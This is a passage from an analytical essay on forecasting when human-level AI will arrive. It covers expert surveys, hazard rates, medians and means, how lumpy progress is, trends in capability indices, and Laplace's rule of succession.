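Grace and colleagues say it is unclear what portion of areas must reach human level before AI as a whole does. Some respondents name a task as their area, such as speech recognition, while others name a method, such as reinforcement learning. Human-level AI presumably doesn't need every method to succeed, since a few could automate all tasks while most of the others remain far from human level. Grace and colleagues still think it would arguably be surprising if most researchers expected their own fields to reach human level at a very different time from AI as a whole. That seems fair for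 a broad sample, but it is weaker support for a list as short and haphazard as Hanson's.

The 2016 answers implied a shorter time to human level for machine learning as a whole than for narrower areas. AI Impacts points out that this is the wrong way round if human-level machine learning implies human level in every subfield. It suggests that people may not assume the whole field takes as long as its slowest part. Perhaps those who answered for machine learning were thinking of a general method that could succeed before anyone had finished applying it to robotics or language, or they may just have been more optimistic.

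### Averages and finished subfields

AI Impacts uses medians throughout, which is sensible because the mean depends on whether the percentages or the totals are averaged. Suppose one researcher estimates 1 percent progress in twenty years and another estimates 20 percent. Their implied totals are 2,000 years and 100 years, which average 1,050 years. Averaging the percentages first gives 10.5 percent, which implies a total of about 190 years.

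The two results differ because they measure different things. Averaging the times gives the average time a subfield takes, and one very slow subfield can dominate that figure. Averaging the percentages treats the two subfields as equal halves of one job and gives the time to finish it at their combined pace. But the faster subfield finishes after 100 years and then has nothing left to contribute, and by year 190 the slower one would be less than a tenth of the way. The 190-year figure makes sense only if progress in one subfield can make up for the lack of it in another.

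The same thing happens with Hanson's thirteen answers from unfinished subfields. If you count "under 1 percent" as 1 percent, "under 0.5 percent" as 0.5 percent and "5 to 10 percent" as 7.5 percent, the individual totals average about 840 years. The average percentage gives about 306 years, and the median gives 400. Three answers, from Hall, Dollar and Husfeldt, make up nearly three quarters of the sum used to calculate the 840-year average.

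A median avoids this because it depends only on the order of the answers. When everyone describes the same twenty years and the number of answers is odd, taking the median before or after converting to years gives the same result. In ESPAI, people had worked for different lengths of time, so each answer needs converting separately before taking the median. Extreme answers would still distort an average. AI Impacts left four projections of more than 1,000 years off its graph, including one from one of the eight veterans, which alone would add at least 125 years to the veterans' average wait.

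The formula gives zero years left for an answer of 100 percent and a negative number for anything higher, which puts the arrival in the past. AI Impacts dropped four answers of 100 percent or more, out of 111, from the 2016 survey because it wanted to know how much progress remained in subfields that hadn't yet reached human level. Restoring them as the shortest times would move the median by only two places in the ranking. In Hanson's sample, leaving out the two answers for constraint satisfaction changes the median from 372 years to 374.

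But the effect grows as more subfields finish. If nine subfields will reach human level after 10, 20, 30 years and so on up to 90, the median wait is 50 years. Forty years later, four have finished. If a new survey leaves those four out, the other five have 10 to 50 years left and the median wait is 30 years, even though the middle subfield of the original nine is only 10 years away. A forecaster who repeats the survey should therefore keep the finished subfields on the list, as Hanson did with constraint satisfaction.

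## Median, mean and chance per year

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson distinguished a median estimate, a mean estimate and a "probability per-unit-time estimate". He said you could turn a long mean into a yearly chance by assuming that the chance is the same every year. A mean of two centuries then gives a 1-in-200 chance for each year. Hanson voiced the natural reaction: "Half-a-percent is pretty high, I guess we better do something". But he thought a figure reached this way would be too high.

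It can also be far too low. Which way it errs depends on how a forecaster spreads the probability over the coming years.

### Survival and hazard

The survival function S(t) is the chance that human-level AI still hasn't arrived t years from now. It starts at 1 and falls over time. The median arrival time is the point where S(t) crosses one half, and the mean is the area under the curve. A thin tail lasting thousands of years can add a lot of area without changing the median, so the mean can be much longer than the median.

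For any year after the first, the hazard rate is higher than the chance that today's forecast gives to that year. Suppose S, the chance that human-level AI has not yet arrived, is 0.80 after 30 years and 0.76 after 31. Today's forecast then gives a 4 percent chance of arrival in year 31. But someone who has reached the end of year 30 without seeing human-level AI should put that chance at 5 percent, which is 0.04 divided by 0.80.

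If you know the hazard at every moment, you can work out the whole survival curve. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this relationship to study why things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still. In the notation of this section, the formula that Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, relies on is

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

where H(t) is the hazard added up from now until t. If the hazard is a constant h, then H(t) is just ht and

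S(t) = e^(−ht)

The mean is the area under this curve, which is 1/h. The median is the time at which S(t) equals one half, which is (ln 2)/h, or about 0.69/h.

Hanson's mean of 200 years therefore corresponds to a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and a median of about 139 years. The chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9 percent, and within twenty years it is 9.5 percent. The chance of waiting more than 600 years is 5 percent.

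A constant hazard is memoryless, so the mean remaining wait never shrinks. If a century passes without success, it is still 200 years. This suits a radioactive particle but fits oddly with an estimate of fractional progress, because a researcher who says that a subfield has come 5 percent of the way thinks it is closer to the goal than it used to be.

This is why Hanson thinks half a percent is too high. He treats it as the extreme case in which AI simply arrives one day. If progress comes in small steps, he expects the wait to be within perhaps 10 percent of the mean. Someone who thinks the field took many years to get halfway should think it much less likely to cover the other half in the next five years than a constant hazard rate implies.

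Forecasts in the big surveys look roughly like a constant yearly chance. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the curve that Grace and colleagues calculated for machines doing every task reached 10 percent after 4 years and 50 percent after 24. A constant 2.9 percent a year would reach those levels after 3.6 and 24 years. Their curve for occupations reached them after 14 and 93 years, about the same as a constant 0.75 percent a year would.

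The respondents don't necessarily think the chance is the same every year. Each curve averages hundreds of people with very different forecasts, and two points don't determine what happens after them. Grace and colleagues also had to choose a shape for each person's curve. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves in which the hazard can rise, fall or stay constant.

Once you allow for the chance of no AGI this century, the dates that the Forecasting Research Institute reports from the 2026 expert panel imply a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. That is about 1.7 percent a year until 2039, 2.6 or 2.7 percent a year until 2065, and 2 percent a year after that. These figures are rough because they combine the median answers to separate questions. So a headline date of 2050 goes with a chance of nearly 2 percent in each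 of the next few years.

### When the hazard itself is uncertain

Nobody knows the hazard, so a forecaster has to spread probability over several possible values. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that human-level AI is fairly near, with a chance of 1 in 20 each year, or remote, with a chance of 1 in 400 each year.

For the next year, the chance is the average of the two, about 2.6 percent. The mean wait is the average of 20 and 400 years, which is 210. To find the median, solve

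½e^(−t/20) + ½e^(−t/400) = ½

which gives about 45 years. A single constant hazard with the same mean of 210 years would have a median of 146 years.

The difference is even larger for early arrival. With two possible hazards, the chance of arrival within ten years is 21 percent, compared with under 5 percent for a single hazard with the same mean. Hanson is right that converting a long mean into a constant yearly chance gives too high a figure when you know roughly how far there is to go, but it can give one several times too low when you don't.

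The forecast changes as years go by without success:

| Years without success | Probability that the hazard is 1 in 20 | Chance in the next year | Median further wait | Mean further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.6% | 45 years | 210 years |
| 20 | 28% | 1.6% | 147 years | 294 years |
| 45 | 11% | 0.75% | 233 years | 360 years |
| 100 | 1% | 0.3% | 274 years | 397 years |

The chance per year falls by more than two thirds over 45 years, even though both possible hazards are constant, because a forecaster who has waited that long is probably in a low-hazard world. Imagine 2,000 worlds, half with the high hazard and half with the low one. After 45 years, human-level AI has still not arrived in about 105 of the high-hazard worlds and 894 of the low-hazard ones. In the next year it will arrive in about 5 of the first group and 2 of the second, which is 0.75 percent of those left.

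Ord makes the same point about a radioactive isotope whose half-life you don't know. Surviving for a long time doesn't make the isotope more stable, but it teaches you that the isotope was probably stable all along: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." The overall hazard rate keeps falling towards the lowest rate in the mixture, a standard result that *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) states for two rates.

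The forecaster in this example learns only whether human-level AI has arrived, but real forecasters can also see what machines learn to do in the meantime. After forty-five years without human-level AI, they might well raise the chance they give the following year if there had been obvious progress, and would lower it if there had been none.

### Why some means are infinite

When the yearly chance could be either of two values, the mean time to arrival depends almost entirely on the lower one. Reducing that value from 1 in 400 to 1 in 4,000 raises the mean from 210 years to 2,010 but barely changes the chance of arrival within ten years.

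If every hazard between 0 and 5 percent a year is equally likely, the chance of arrival within ten years is again about 21 percent, and the median is 32 years. But the mean is infinite, because the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero.

You can see this by adding up the mean in pieces. Hazards between 2.5 and 5 percent have half of the probability and contribute about 14 years to the mean. Hazards between 1.25 and 2.5 percent have half as much probability, but the waits are twice as long, so they also contribute about 14 years. Each further halving of the hazard range adds the same amount, and the halving can continue forever, so the total grows without limit.

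Ord shows that the tail eventually becomes exponential if you are certain that the hazard is above some minimum. The mean is then finite, but it depends on the minimum. It is about 125 years with a minimum of 1 in 10,000 a year, and about 216 years with a minimum of 1 in a million. The median is 32 years in both cases. A forecaster could not use any evidence about AI to determine which minimum is right, and it is hard to think of a decision that should depend on it.

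Some forecasting rules that people use also give infinite means. One is the version of Laplace's rule that *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) recommends for events that have never happened. The mean is also infinite if there is any chance that human-level AI never arrives. The 2026 panel gave a 20 percent chance of no AGI before 2100. If even a small part of that is a chance that AGI never arrives, the panel's forecast has no finite mean, though its median is still somewhere in the late 2050s.

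### Which number suits which decision

If the hazard is a constant 0.5 percent a year, there are at least three defensible estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. The single most likely year is the next one, because AI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived in any year before that. The median wait is 139 years and the mean is 200.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) studied what happens when nobody specifies whether forecasters should give the mean or the median. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared several forecasters, including a statistician who knew how the prices arose and predicted the true mean each day, and a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. The statistician easily beat the pessimist on squared error, which punishes large misses heavily. On absolute error, which is the size of the miss, the pessimist did slightly better,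 averaging 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. A forecaster who knew the scoring rule and gave the median instead would have scored 0.86.

The mean is the best single forecast under squared error and the median under absolute error. Most people who argue about AI timelines don't say which one they are giving, so two people with identical beliefs could name dates decades apart.

The median is usually the sensible choice for planning around the typical case. It is equally likely to be too early or too late, and extremely long waits don't distort it.

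The mean matters when costs add up throughout the wait. Suppose a foundation pays a research group $1 million a year until human-level AI arrives. With the two possible hazards from the earlier example, its expected total bill is $210 million, ignoring interest, but the bill has an even chance of being less than $45 million. A foundation with many unrelated commitments of this kind could budget with the mean, because the long and short waits would roughly balance. Human-level AI arrives only once, so there are no other waits to balance a long or short one.

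To price insurance against human-level AI arriving next year, one needs the hazard, not the median. If arrival that year would cost someone $1 billion, a fair premium for one year's cover is $5 million at a hazard of 0.5 percent and about $26 million at 2.6 percent. The insurer would also need to recalculate the premium every year, since in the two-hazard example it would fall to $7.5 million after 45 years without success.

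A model by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies this reasoning to the stock market. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, assumes that a sudden leap in AI could cut ordinary investors' consumption by a quarter while roughly tripling the dividends of AI companies. Investors therefore buy AI stocks partly as insurance. If the chance of the leap is 1 percent in each period, AI stocks trade at about twice as high a multiple of their dividends as other stocks. Taking a period as a year, these investors expect to wait a century on average, and they still pay double. The size of the effect depends on assumptions that Chen chose for illustration. (By Chen's own account, AI agents wrote everything except the preface, which points out that one of the paper's other results is wrong as stated.)

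Many decisions have a deadline several years away, and for these the useful number is the chance that human-level AI arrives before the deadline. In the 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord considers whether to write another book. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have its effect, and gives a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world before then. That risk reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth, which may not be enough to change the decision. Ord's median of 2038 isn't enough to work this out, because forecasts with the same median can give different chances for the next five years.

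Ord also shows how much information a single date leaves out, using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives within about a year and another 10 percent that it takes more than 25. By Ord's reading, the forecast implies a 28 percent chance that it arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next one and 37 percent later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would therefore probably be wrong about when it arrives.

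### What a progress estimate leaves open

A researcher who reports 5 percent of the way in twenty years implies another 380 years at constant speed. It's tempting to call this the researcher's median or mean, but the calculation contains no uncertainty, so it is neither. To get a median, a mean or a yearly chance, someone has to add an assumption about how wrong the 380 years could be. Here are five possible assumptions:

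| What the 380 years means | Median | Mean | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true wait, give or take about 10 percent | 380 years | 380 years | Practically zero |
| The mean, with a constant hazard | 263 years | 380 years | 2.6% |
| The median, with a constant hazard | 380 years | 548 years | 1.8% |
| The median, with a 10 percent chance of under 38 years and a 10 percent chance of over 3,800 (a lognormal curve) | 380 years | About 1,900 years | 2.1% |
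| The true wait, give or take about 10 percent, but with a 10 percent chance that the method is worthless and the hazard is 1 in 20 a year | 375 years | 344 years | 3.9% |

Under the last assumption, someone who almost entirely accepts Hanson's method is 90 percent confident that human-level AI is more than two centuries away, but still gives it about a 4 percent chance of arriving this decade. All of that 4 percent comes from the possibility that the method is wrong, so asking researchers more carefully whether they have come 5 or 6 percent of the way would barely reduce it.

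Someone can consistently estimate that human-level AI is centuries away and give it a few percent chance of arriving this decade. People who disagree about that chance must disagree about how far to trust the estimate of centuries, but they rarely discuss this directly.

*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* argues that "nobody knows when AGI is coming" is much easier to defend than the claim that it definitely won't come in the next twenty years. It acknowledges that Hanson gave the impression of making the second claim but didn't quite make it. Complete certainty about twenty years does seem impossible to justify. But "nobody knows" doesn't give a probability, since a forecaster could say it while putting the chance of AGI in that period at 1 percent or at 40 percent.

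The range of the fifteen answers in Hanson's survey reflects differences between subfields, so it doesn't give a probability distribution for when human-level AI as a whole will arrive. If it did, the two answers for constraint satisfaction would imply a 2 in 15 chance that human-level AI arrived before the survey began.

ESPAI avoids this problem in its questions about dates, because each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, which describe a spread. Hanson could, for example, have asked his researchers how likely the next ten years were to bring more progress than the last hundred. Without their answers, any estimate of the chance of an early arrival depends on an assumption about how uneven progress is.

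## How steady or uneven progress changes the chance of an early arrival

Hanson calls this unevenness "lumpiness", the extent to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. His figure of a 1 in 200 chance each year fits the lumpiest case, in which a single advance could come at any time and would be enough for human-level AI.

Suppose human-level AI needs a long series of small advances. It could arrive next year only if all of them came within the year. Over a long series, the quick steps and the slow ones mostly cancel out, so the total wait is close to the mean. Dividing one by the mean wait therefore greatly overstates the chance of an early arrival.

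### A model with k steps

Suppose human-level AI needs k advances, one after another. Each has a constant yearly chance of arriving once the previous one is done, and takes 200/k years on average, so the total averages 200 years whatever k is. The standard deviation of each wait equals its mean, 200/k. Variances of independent waits add, so the total has a variance of k × (200/k)², or 200²/k, and a standard deviation of 200/√k, which is 1/√k of the mean.

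The number of advances that come within t years follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = kt/200. Human-level AI arrives in time if that number is at least k, which has the probability

1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Here are the results for a mean of 200 years:

| Steps needed | Spread as a share of the mean | Chance within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
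| 1 | 100% | 4.9% | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.47% | 9% | 26% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.006% | 1.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 32% | 1 in 6 billion | 0.03% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Hanson's guess that the wait would be within about 10 percent of the mean corresponds to 100 equal steps, but his argument holds with far fewer. Compared with one step, two steps cut the ten-year chance by a factor of ten, and four cut it by a factor of more than 800. The effect is much weaker over a century, and four steps still leave a 14 percent chance.

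### How many steps are left?

The table is for a forecaster who knows how many steps remain. Someone who knew that three of the four steps were done would expect the last one to take 50 years on average, with a 2 percent chance of finishing it each year, four times the yearly chance in the one-step case. So needing many steps makes an early arrival very unlikely at the start of the series, but not near its end.

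Suppose a forecaster knows that each step takes about 50 years but thinks the number of steps left is equally likely to be anything from one to seven. The average is still four steps and the mean wait is still 200 years. But the chance of arrival within ten years is 2.9 percent, about 500 times what it was with exactly four steps. Roughly nine tenths of that chance comes from the possibility that only one step is left.

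A forecaster who is very unsure how much progress remains gets nearly the same chance of an early arrival whether progress comes in large steps or small ones. For example, if each step takes two years and any number of steps from 1 to 199 is equally likely to remain, the chance of arrival within ten years is 2.5 percent.

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson accepted that if you have no idea how close you are, the moment of arrival is still "relatively random". But he thinks "we can roughly guess that we're not almost there." He bases this on the views of people who have worked in AI for a long time, and said he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience thought that solving one more problem would be enough.

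The figures in the table hold only if these researchers can judge the remaining distance extremely reliably. In the four-step example, even a 1 in 3,000 chance that only one step is left contributes as much to the ten-year chance as all the other possibilities together, and a 5 percent chance contributes nearly a percentage point. Nobody can be 99.97 percent confident that more than one step is left when the distance has no unit of measurement.

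The agreement Hanson described has also weakened since 2019, now that OpenAI's president thinks AGI is here. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the 2026 expert panel still expected it to be decades away. But a forecaster can no longer claim that people who know the field well all agree.

Hanson suggested keeping a list of the difficult aspects of problems and having experts record which of them AI can handle. People could use the list as a warning that human-level AI was getting close. It would be more useful than a single percentage because it would show which steps were thought to remain.

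### Are most advances small?

Hanson's most concrete evidence for small advances is citations. He says most papers receive few citations, and that the most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total. He finds the same distribution in every field and period, including mathematics, which people like to think of as consisting of a few powerful results.

This uniformity is a problem for Hanson's argument, because we can't use a measure that comes out the same for every field to tell whether AI is lumpier than the others. He allows that lumpiness may vary "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't capture. Citation counts also measure how often researchers mention a paper, which may have little to do with how much the paper improved what machines can do.

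Hanson says that studies of innovation find much the same pattern of many small improvements and a few bigger ones. Big ideas usually need many smaller ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. He remembers a record of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. Even the biggest jumps in it were a small part of the total progress. But a record like this starts after the first locomotive, so it leaves out the invention itself.

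Hanson (2019) also argues from economics. *How lumpy AI services?* begins with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would merge into a few firms that ran everything. In most industries this hasn't happened. A firm that made one enormous advance could move far beyond its rivals' reach, but rivals have time to catch up if progress comes in small steps. So the survival of competition is some evidence that advances are usually small, though antitrust law might also explain it.

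Hanson also draws on his own years in AI research. Papers would present a box diagram of a system's architecture as though it explained the system's success, but he thought good systems succeeded because somebody had put a lot of work into making them run. He proposed testing this by building systems with different architectures and amounts of effort. If a better architecture improved performance by 10 percent, his view would stand. If it improved performance by a factor of 10 or 100, one team could suddenly leap ahead of the others.

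AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) tries to count jumps more systematically. Its researchers followed 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to explosives, and calculated how many years earlier each new data point came than it would have at the previous rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, they would count a jump of 95 years, because 100 years of progress had happened in five.

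They found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, 39 of them of more than a century, produced by 63 separate events. Many of these jumps depend on patchy early data. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and Grace (2020) counts another five that clearly produced a jump of between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a message across the ocean.

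About a third of the trends (32 percent) had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. This share can't be applied to all technologies, because the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous (AI Impacts, 2019). One of the investigators acknowledges in a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* that the results aren't evidence of how common such jumps are overall. They give at most a loose upper limit on that frequency.

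The share of progress that came from large jumps is closer to what Hanson means by lumpiness. Clear jumps of more than a century supplied 14 percent of the progress in an average trend, and 38 percent in the trends that had at least one. To apply the higher figure to AI, suppose that the average wait is 200 years, made up of 124 years of steady work and a single unpredictable advance that takes 76 years on average. The standard deviation of the wait is then 76 years, so progress is far from smooth. But human-level AI can't arrive in less than 124 years, so even this fairly lumpy history supports Hanson's view of the next decade, provided that all 124 years of steady work lie ahead.

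The type of measure also matters. Of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, 11 had a jump of more than a century's progress. There were no such jumps in the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Human-level AI is more like this second group, though six trends is a small sample.

Two of the trends came from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that helped set off the deep learning boom, entered the main competition in 2012. (The researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.)

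AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that the default chance of a large jump is low. It finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The default chance excludes cases where a measure first rises from zero, since otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as an infinite jump. That exclusion is reasonable for counting jumps, but some people expect human-level AI to depend on an ability that machines don't yet have at all, which would also start from zero.

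### When one advance helps many subfields

AlexNet mattered far more than its effect on image recognition scores would suggest, because researchers went on to use neural networks for speech, translation and games. The k-step model leaves this out because it treats each advance as an independent chance event.

In the earlier case with four steps of 50 years each, there might also be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody finds a general method that makes all the remaining steps unnecessary. The mean wait would then fall only from 200 years to 177, but the chance of arrival within ten years would rise from 0.006 percent to 1 percent, nearly all of it from the general method. A forecaster who uses the 0.006 percent figure therefore has to be almost certain that no such method exists.

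Hanson doubts that there is one. He thinks intelligence consists of many tools that are each only partly general, as in industry, where most of the value lies in specific tools and little in the most general ones. In his view, people who expect a few huge advances assume that intelligence is simple underneath. If it has ten pieces, each piece is big, but if it has 100,000, nearly all of them must be small.

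He also warns against thinking that we understand the brain once we understand most of its volume. A program may spend 90 percent of its time on 100 of its 100,000 lines of code. A brain works in parallel, so he expects the equivalent of those 100 lines to fill 90 percent of the space. Someone could understand that part perfectly and still know very little about how the brain as a whole works.

Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Human and chimpanzee brains are much alike, yet only humans have built cities and computers. Hanson agrees that the brains differ little. On his account, our ancestors got slightly better at watching and copying others, controlling fine movements and making distinct sounds. Together these improvements crossed a threshold that let people accumulate culture, which eventually led to cities and computers.

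Hanson treats this as evidence against one big change in the brain's architecture, and it may well be. It is also an example of modest changes producing an enormous difference in ability. If AI has a similar threshold, researchers could add small improvements at a steady rate and still see a sudden change in what the systems can do. They might also badly misjudge the remaining distance, since nothing about a chimpanzee's brain makes it obvious how little is missing. But people needed many thousands of years to accumulate their culture, so crossing the threshold did not produce modern abilities immediately.

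Recent scores suggest that some subfields now advance together. Twenty years ago, a program that proved theorems was no help in writing a web browser. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering on versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. At the recent pace of the main index, that six-point gap equals about five months of progress. But answers in both subjects can be checked automatically, which makes them convenient to train on, and the scores don't show that robotics is keeping up.

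### Smooth, but faster

Human-level AI could arrive early without a jump in progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's prediction that within a few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months. In the same passage, he says that innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy.

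The best recent data on AI fit this description. According to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, models were improving by 6 points a year until September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score has since risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year.

The frontier moved somewhat unevenly. GPT-4 set a record of 126 in March 2023, which stood until Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point in February 2024. The largest single rise in the reasoning era was 6 points, when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by much more than 3 points. AI Impacts would not have counted any of these rises as a jump, because they amount to months of progress and it required at least ten years' worth.

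The switch to reasoning models was a small jump. Epoch AI's two trend lines are nearly 5 points apart in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. The faster progress that followed mattered more, adding about 14 points on top of the jump by June 2026.

A forecaster who extended the old trend from September 2024 would have expected a score of about 146 in November 2026, and 174 only in 2031. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. This was high even for the faster trend, since the forecast for that week was 168, with a 90 percent range from 164.5 to 174.1. But most of the four-year lead over the old trend had built up through a series of ordinary releases.

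This supports Hanson's view on lumpiness but weakens his overall forecast. If progress is smooth, the wait should be close to the forecaster's mean, provided that mean is right. An estimate of 200 years based on the average pace over twenty years will be too long if the pace more than doubles, even if no single release looks surprising.

The data aren't enough to tell whether the speed-up was sudden. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

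The fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. But the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and progress may have sped up less in areas where answers are harder to check. The general method that critics of Hanson have in mind would need to work in those areas too.

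The trend seems to have continued inside the companies. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic reported a score of 186.3 for an internal model on its own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The gap was about the same as that between two of Anthropic's earlier models, and a commenter described it as on trend.

An index like this probably makes progress look smoother than it is. If a model suddenly learns to do something no earlier model could, but this affects only one or two of many benchmarks, the combined score will barely move. The index's points also have no known relation to the distance Hanson asked researchers about. Nobody has established which score would count as human level, or whether the last 10 points before it would be as easy to gain as the previous 10.

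In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, fell short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

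## Estimating the yearly chance from decades of failure alone

A forecaster can estimate the yearly chance more simply by using only the fact that nobody has built human-level AI and ignoring how well any of these models did. By that measure, the field has failed every year since 1956, when, by most accounts, researchers founded it at a meeting at Dartmouth College. The forecaster doesn't have to judge how far the field still has to go, how many steps that will take or whether progress is speeding up.

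### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of successes by the number of trials gives a poor estimate, because it makes you certain after three sunrises and gives no chance to anything that hasn't happened yet.

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For a given p, the chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over every possible p gives

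∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance that n + 1 trials all fail is 1/(n + 2). So if the first n have failed, the next one fails too with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and succeeds with probability

1/(n + 2)

You get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record and then dividing successes by trials.

Davidson applies the rule to AGI with each calendar year as a trial. From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, or 1.5 percent. This is three times the 1 in 200 that Hanson derived from a mean wait of two centuries and thought too high. To find the chance by 2036, multiply the chances of failure for the next sixteen years:

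65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That is about 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

### What is wrong with the rule

In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Even someone who knew nothing about AI could tell that these chances are far too high, because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. The 64 years of failure since then have lowered the estimate a lot, but it would now be lower still if it had started from a more sensible figure.

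The rule's estimate also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83 percent, and with one-month trials it is 99 percent. This happens because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success however short it is.

Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for ten years. They want to know the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 67 percent. The other counts ten separate years and gets 52 percent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50 percent, and Sevilla and Erdil take this limit as their "time-invariant" rule. After T years without a success, the chance of no success in the next t years is

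1/(1 + t/T)

Measuring T and t in days or decades gives the same result, because only their ratio matters. For AGI, the rule gives a 64/80 chance of continued failure, which is again a 20 percent chance of success by 2036. Trial length made little difference by 2020 even under Laplace's rule, which gives 19.5 percent with two-year trials and 20.0 percent with one-month trials.

So the new rule is more consistent than Laplace's but just as optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this, and warn against using it when success probably takes a long time and the record is short. The rule always gives even odds that the wait will last at least as long again as it already has. Davidson shows how silly this can be with the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would guess that it will stand for just one more month, because most buildings last much longer.

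If an event happens often, the starting assumption soon matters less. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using only the last three earthquakes of that size, they get 62 percent with a starting assumption that doesn't depend on the unit of time, and 76 percent with Laplace's rule. Using the last fourteen, they get about 56 and 60 percent. AGI has never happened, so the starting assumption affects its estimate much more.

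### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's picture of repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four things:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure. Laplace's is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's is 1, the imaginary success mentioned above.
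- The start time is when failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The trial definition is usually one calendar year, but a trial can also be a certain amount of research or computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial succeeds with probability

1/(N + n/v)

Suppose you arrive in a country you know nothing about, and it doesn't rain for ten days. If you started with a 1/2 chance of rain each day and one virtual success, your estimate is now 1/12. If you started with 1/50 instead, it is 1/60. The dry days cut the high estimate to a sixth of its starting value but hardly changed the low one, because someone who expects rain one day in fifty isn't surprised by ten dry days.

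The more virtual successes you assume, the more firmly you hold your starting estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower the estimate to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/150 with one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks 1/600 is an overreaction, because fifty failures aren't very surprising when the chance of success is 1 in 100 per trial. With ten virtual successes, the estimate seems to respond too little, since even a hundred failures would only lower it to 1/110. Davidson prefers values between a half and one, and mostly uses one.

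With one virtual success, the yearly chances of failure cancel in the same way as before. The chance of AGI within k more years, after n failed ones, is

k/(b + n + k), where b = 1/(first-trial probability) − 1

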